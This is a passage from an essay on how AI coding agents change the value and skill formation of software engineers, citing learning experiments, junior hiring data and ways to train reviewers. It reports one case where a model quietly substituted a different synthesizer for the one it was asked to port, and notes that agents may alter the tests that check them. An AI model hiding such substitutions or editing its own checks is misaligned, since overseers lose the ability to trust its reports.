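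Somebody also has to sign for the argument as a whole, including the doubts that remain. Otherwise the pharmacist, the engineer and the ward manager could each sign honestly for their own part without anyone checking that every set of scales uses kilograms.

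## What happens to the value of engineers?

A signature is useful only if the signer can judge the evidence, and most engineers learned to judge code by writing it. Agents now write much of the code, and people disagree about what employers will still need engineers for.

### What people expect

De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the real work of engineering has always been deciding what a system must do and which failures it must tolerate. If agents write the code, engineers can spend more time on those decisions, so their role changes without shrinking. Monperrus similarly expects in *The End of Code Review* that developers will state requirements precisely enough for agents to act on, and judge results at the level of the whole system. Willison argues that because almost anyone can get a model to write a thousand-line change, the valuable contribution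 is a change that comes with good evidence that it works.

The economic case for this view is that when code becomes easy to produce, whatever else a project needs becomes the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI can hardly replace human effort in producing software, which supports this argument.

Others expect agents to take over specification, design and judgement too. Models improve fastest at tasks that a program can score, and researchers keep finding ways to score more of them. The best model that Agarwal and colleagues tested already wrote correct specifications for most contest problems. If this continues, engineers might train for a long time to move into work that agents can do a few years later. A student in one of the experiments below wondered "what's the point of learning all this" if AI can build it.

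LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) argues that deep expertise keeps its value because checking depends on it. In its example, Sam Aaron, who created the music-programming tool Sonic Pi, asked a model to run SuperCollider, a 30-year-old sound synthesizer, inside a web browser. Half an hour later the model returned a demo that played sound, which anyone who only listened might have accepted. But the model had failed to get SuperCollider working and had written a different synthesizer instead, without saying so.

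Aaron credits many years of development experience, but had no background in JavaScript and didn't know how SuperCollider worked internally. Being good at questioning results can therefore make up for some missing knowledge. Knowing the particular code also helps, as it did for the people who searched for planted faults in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues.

Even if specifying and judging become more valuable, engineers may not be the ones doing them. The mug shop's owner has to decide the refund rule, and a pharmacist has to decide the dose. The operator whom Ferris and Bonilla interviewed built a healthcare platform with no formal training in software engineering, so some of the value may go to people who know the business. But her monitors failed in ways that an experienced engineer might well have anticipated. For example, they confirmed the steps of a backup without checking that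 anyone could restore it.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two small tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as running a timer while other functions work. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. All the programmers had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

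The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill a reviewer most needs. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably helped them learn. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and those without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

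AI didn't clearly save time either. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance, though four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second task. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
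|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

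The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but the groups are tiny. Nobody assigned people to the groups either, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent, which requires less work from its user than a chat assistant. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board. Some students had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

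The agent's users produced more accurate games in less time. The researchers then asked all the students about their own code.

| Question about their own code | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in your program? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would the website do if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

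The agent's users barely recognised their own programs, scoring little better on the question about snippets than the 50% expected from guessing. But they could predict what a change would do to the website about as well as the others. That ability might be enough for trying out a feature, but a reviewer also has to know what each part of the code is for.

Finally, the students had 20 minutes to extend their games, for example by adding a reset button, this time all using only the chatbot. The agent users lost most of their earlier lead and scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting from better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points, while understanding that code less well lowered them by about 20. These estimates assume their statistical model captures everything else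 that mattered, such as prior ability.

The students who had used the agent rated their own understanding lower, but most still preferred the agent for future tasks. One admitted that they rarely reviewed its changes, even though they expected this to be harmful in the long run.

Both experiments used older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and lasted a couple of hours at most. They show that people learn less about code they didn't write, but they can't show whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Records of how people use AI at work won't easily fill this gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records mostly show skilled people using what they already know, and little about how newcomers become skilled.

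### Where will the next reviewers come from?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories and aircraft. Automation leaves people to handle the cases that the machine can't, but takes away the everyday practice that would prepare them. Today's senior engineers learned to recognise faults partly by making them and spending hours working out why their programs failed. If a new engineer's agent fixes every error within seconds, the engineer may become senior without that practice.

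*Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) presents an economic model of education. One version of the model assumes that basic skill keeps its value because people need it to direct AI, that advanced expertise still earns a premium, and that AI replaces the skills in between. If these assumptions are right, engineers have to spend years at a level that employers have little reason to pay for before they become experts. A company that pays for those years anyway may then lose the engineer to a competitor.

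Agents also make it harder to tell how skilled an engineer is. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who knew more about web development wrote better games with the chatbot. With the agent, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the finished game, but it still predicted how well students understood their code. A manager who judges candidates by finished work could therefore hire someone who can't catch the agent's mistakes. Asking candidates to find faults in unfamiliar code would be more informative.

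Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Few programmers can check the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and most never need to. Ferris and Bonilla recount that checking every instruction became impractical after the FORTRAN compiler automated much of the work of writing them in the 1950s. Engineers turned instead to standard test programs, proofs about compilers and random comparisons between them.

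The same could happen with agents wherever tests and proofs can replace reading code. But a compiler translates a program whose meaning is already exact, while an agent has to infer what a vague request means and may be able to change the tests that check its work. Some people also still have to understand machine instructions, for example to repair a compiler. Society may need far fewer experts in reading code, but it still has to train them.

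### How much judgement have agents taken over?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on part of what researchers call taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. For each of eight AI research problems, the model described the experiments it wanted. One separate coding agent wrote all the code and reported the results, so that the models' own coding skill wouldn't affect their scores. The researchers also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

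Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of processor time to match a result for which an expert used 40. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Opus also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

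This is strong evidence that agents can do some work that people used to call judgement. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and chose ones with quick feedback and a clear score. Finding out why a database is slow is similar, because an engineer can try a change and measure the result within minutes. But whether a customer who returns one of three mugs should lose the discount depends on what the shop wants, and the effect on customers may take months to appear. The experts also couldn't use AI to design or interpret their experiments, so the results don't show whether Opus does better alone than an expert working with it.

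OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similarly fast progress in the company's own research teams. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Researchers had assigned these tasks to the agents, so a person had already decided that each was worth doing. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. OpenAI probably wouldn't let researchers direct that much computing if their judgement added nothing.

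AI companies apparently haven't delegated their largest decisions to agents. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. In *rTaste*'s own experiments, agents read a recent paper and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments. On average, a team of agents proposed no better experiments than one agent running the same model, and agents were poor at judging their own proposals.

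Agents also have trouble finding out what people want, as they did in the simulated company that Faisal describes. So the forecast that judgement will be automated already looks right for choices that someone can score quickly, but unproven for choices about what to build. Engineers can therefore do valuable work now by helping to decide what to build. But OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, so that work may not stay valuable for the decades that an 18-year-old choosing a career has to plan for.

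### Jobs and pay

The clearest change in the job market so far is that employers need fewer beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. They found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up.

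AI was only one possible cause. The fall began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do little of a junior developer's job. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A tax change that year also required American companies to deduct software development costs over several years.

To separate AI from the other causes, the economists compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same company and over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affects the whole company, such as higher interest rates. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations still fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The pattern remained when the economists left out technology companies, so the tax change and the end of the pandemic boom can't easily explain all of it. But the 13% figure covers many occupations,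 including customer service, and doesn't show how much of the 20% fall among young developers was due to AI.

Pay changed much less than employment. The economists found little difference in pay trends between age groups or between more and less exposed jobs, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than paying them less. Average pay can understate the damage because it leaves out people who never got a job.

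Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini at Harvard reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from the employment histories of workers at about 285,000 American firms. After firms adopted generative AI, their junior employment fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer junior staff. Their senior employment kept growing. Firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate AI's effect either.

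In March 2026 the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but did find tentative signs that hiring of young workers had slowed. Agents have improved a lot since the period these studies cover, so the effects could now be larger.

Agents don't always lead a company to employ fewer engineers. LeadDev reported in April 2026 that Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, had about twice as many pull requests as a year earlier and about 40% more engineers, or roughly 43% more pull requests per engineer. Honeycomb also had a growing backlog of changes to review, which gives a company a reason to hire people who can check code, usually experienced engineers. If every company hires them and none trains beginners, experienced engineers will eventually become scarce.

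### How engineers could keep the ability to check

One proposal is for engineers to write some code without AI, such as one small feature a month. The experiments above support this indirectly, because people who wrote their own code understood it better. Neither experiment tested whether occasional practice preserves a skill for years, or how much practice is enough.

Getting people to work unaided may also be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The participants were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning Trio, and engineers might cooperate more if they had time set aside and no deadline.

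A milder version is to make AI help slightly costly, so that people try a problem before asking. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles. Participants' average score rose by 1.95 points without AI, by 1.66 when asking for help was expensive, and by 1.32 when it was cheap. This order is consistent with easy help reducing learning, but the evidence is weak, because even the largest difference, between no AI and cheap AI, could plausibly be due to chance.

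Another proposal is for engineers to explain a change in their own words before anyone approves it. For the refund code, an engineer might have to explain from memory why two clicks on "refund" can't pay a customer twice. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people remember material better after recalling it than after rereading it, so this should help engineers learn the code as well as check it.

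It matters who does the explaining. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the two people who questioned the assistant about its code scored 86%, but two people are far too few to establish anything. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the questions about it, while students who pasted in the task's instructions averaged 65%. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78%, compared with 62% for those who moved on without reviewing them. But the students who went file by file also knew more beforehand, and even they understood their code less well than the average student who had written the code themselves.

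Engineers at Honeycomb have tried guiding an agent together in one room. They discuss the code as the agent writes it, so more than one person understands it. The session also meets the company's rule that a second person must review every change. The company finds this works best on new projects. It hasn't reported whether the engineers find more faults afterwards.

Teams could also train reviewers by planting faults in copies of old pull requests, where nobody could release them by accident, and then showing reviewers what they missed. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then tells screeners whether they missed one. Oertel, Tufano and their colleagues planted faults in their studies to measure how well people review, but didn't test whether practising on planted faults makes people better at it.

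The choice of faults would matter. Swapping a plus sign for a minus is an easy way to plant a fault, but agents that work until their tests pass are more likely to leave out a case or misread the request. A team could collect more realistic examples from its own history by saving agent changes that reviewers approved but someone later had to fix. These exercises are better for teaching than for ranking people, because an engineer who finds 13 of 20 planted faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%.
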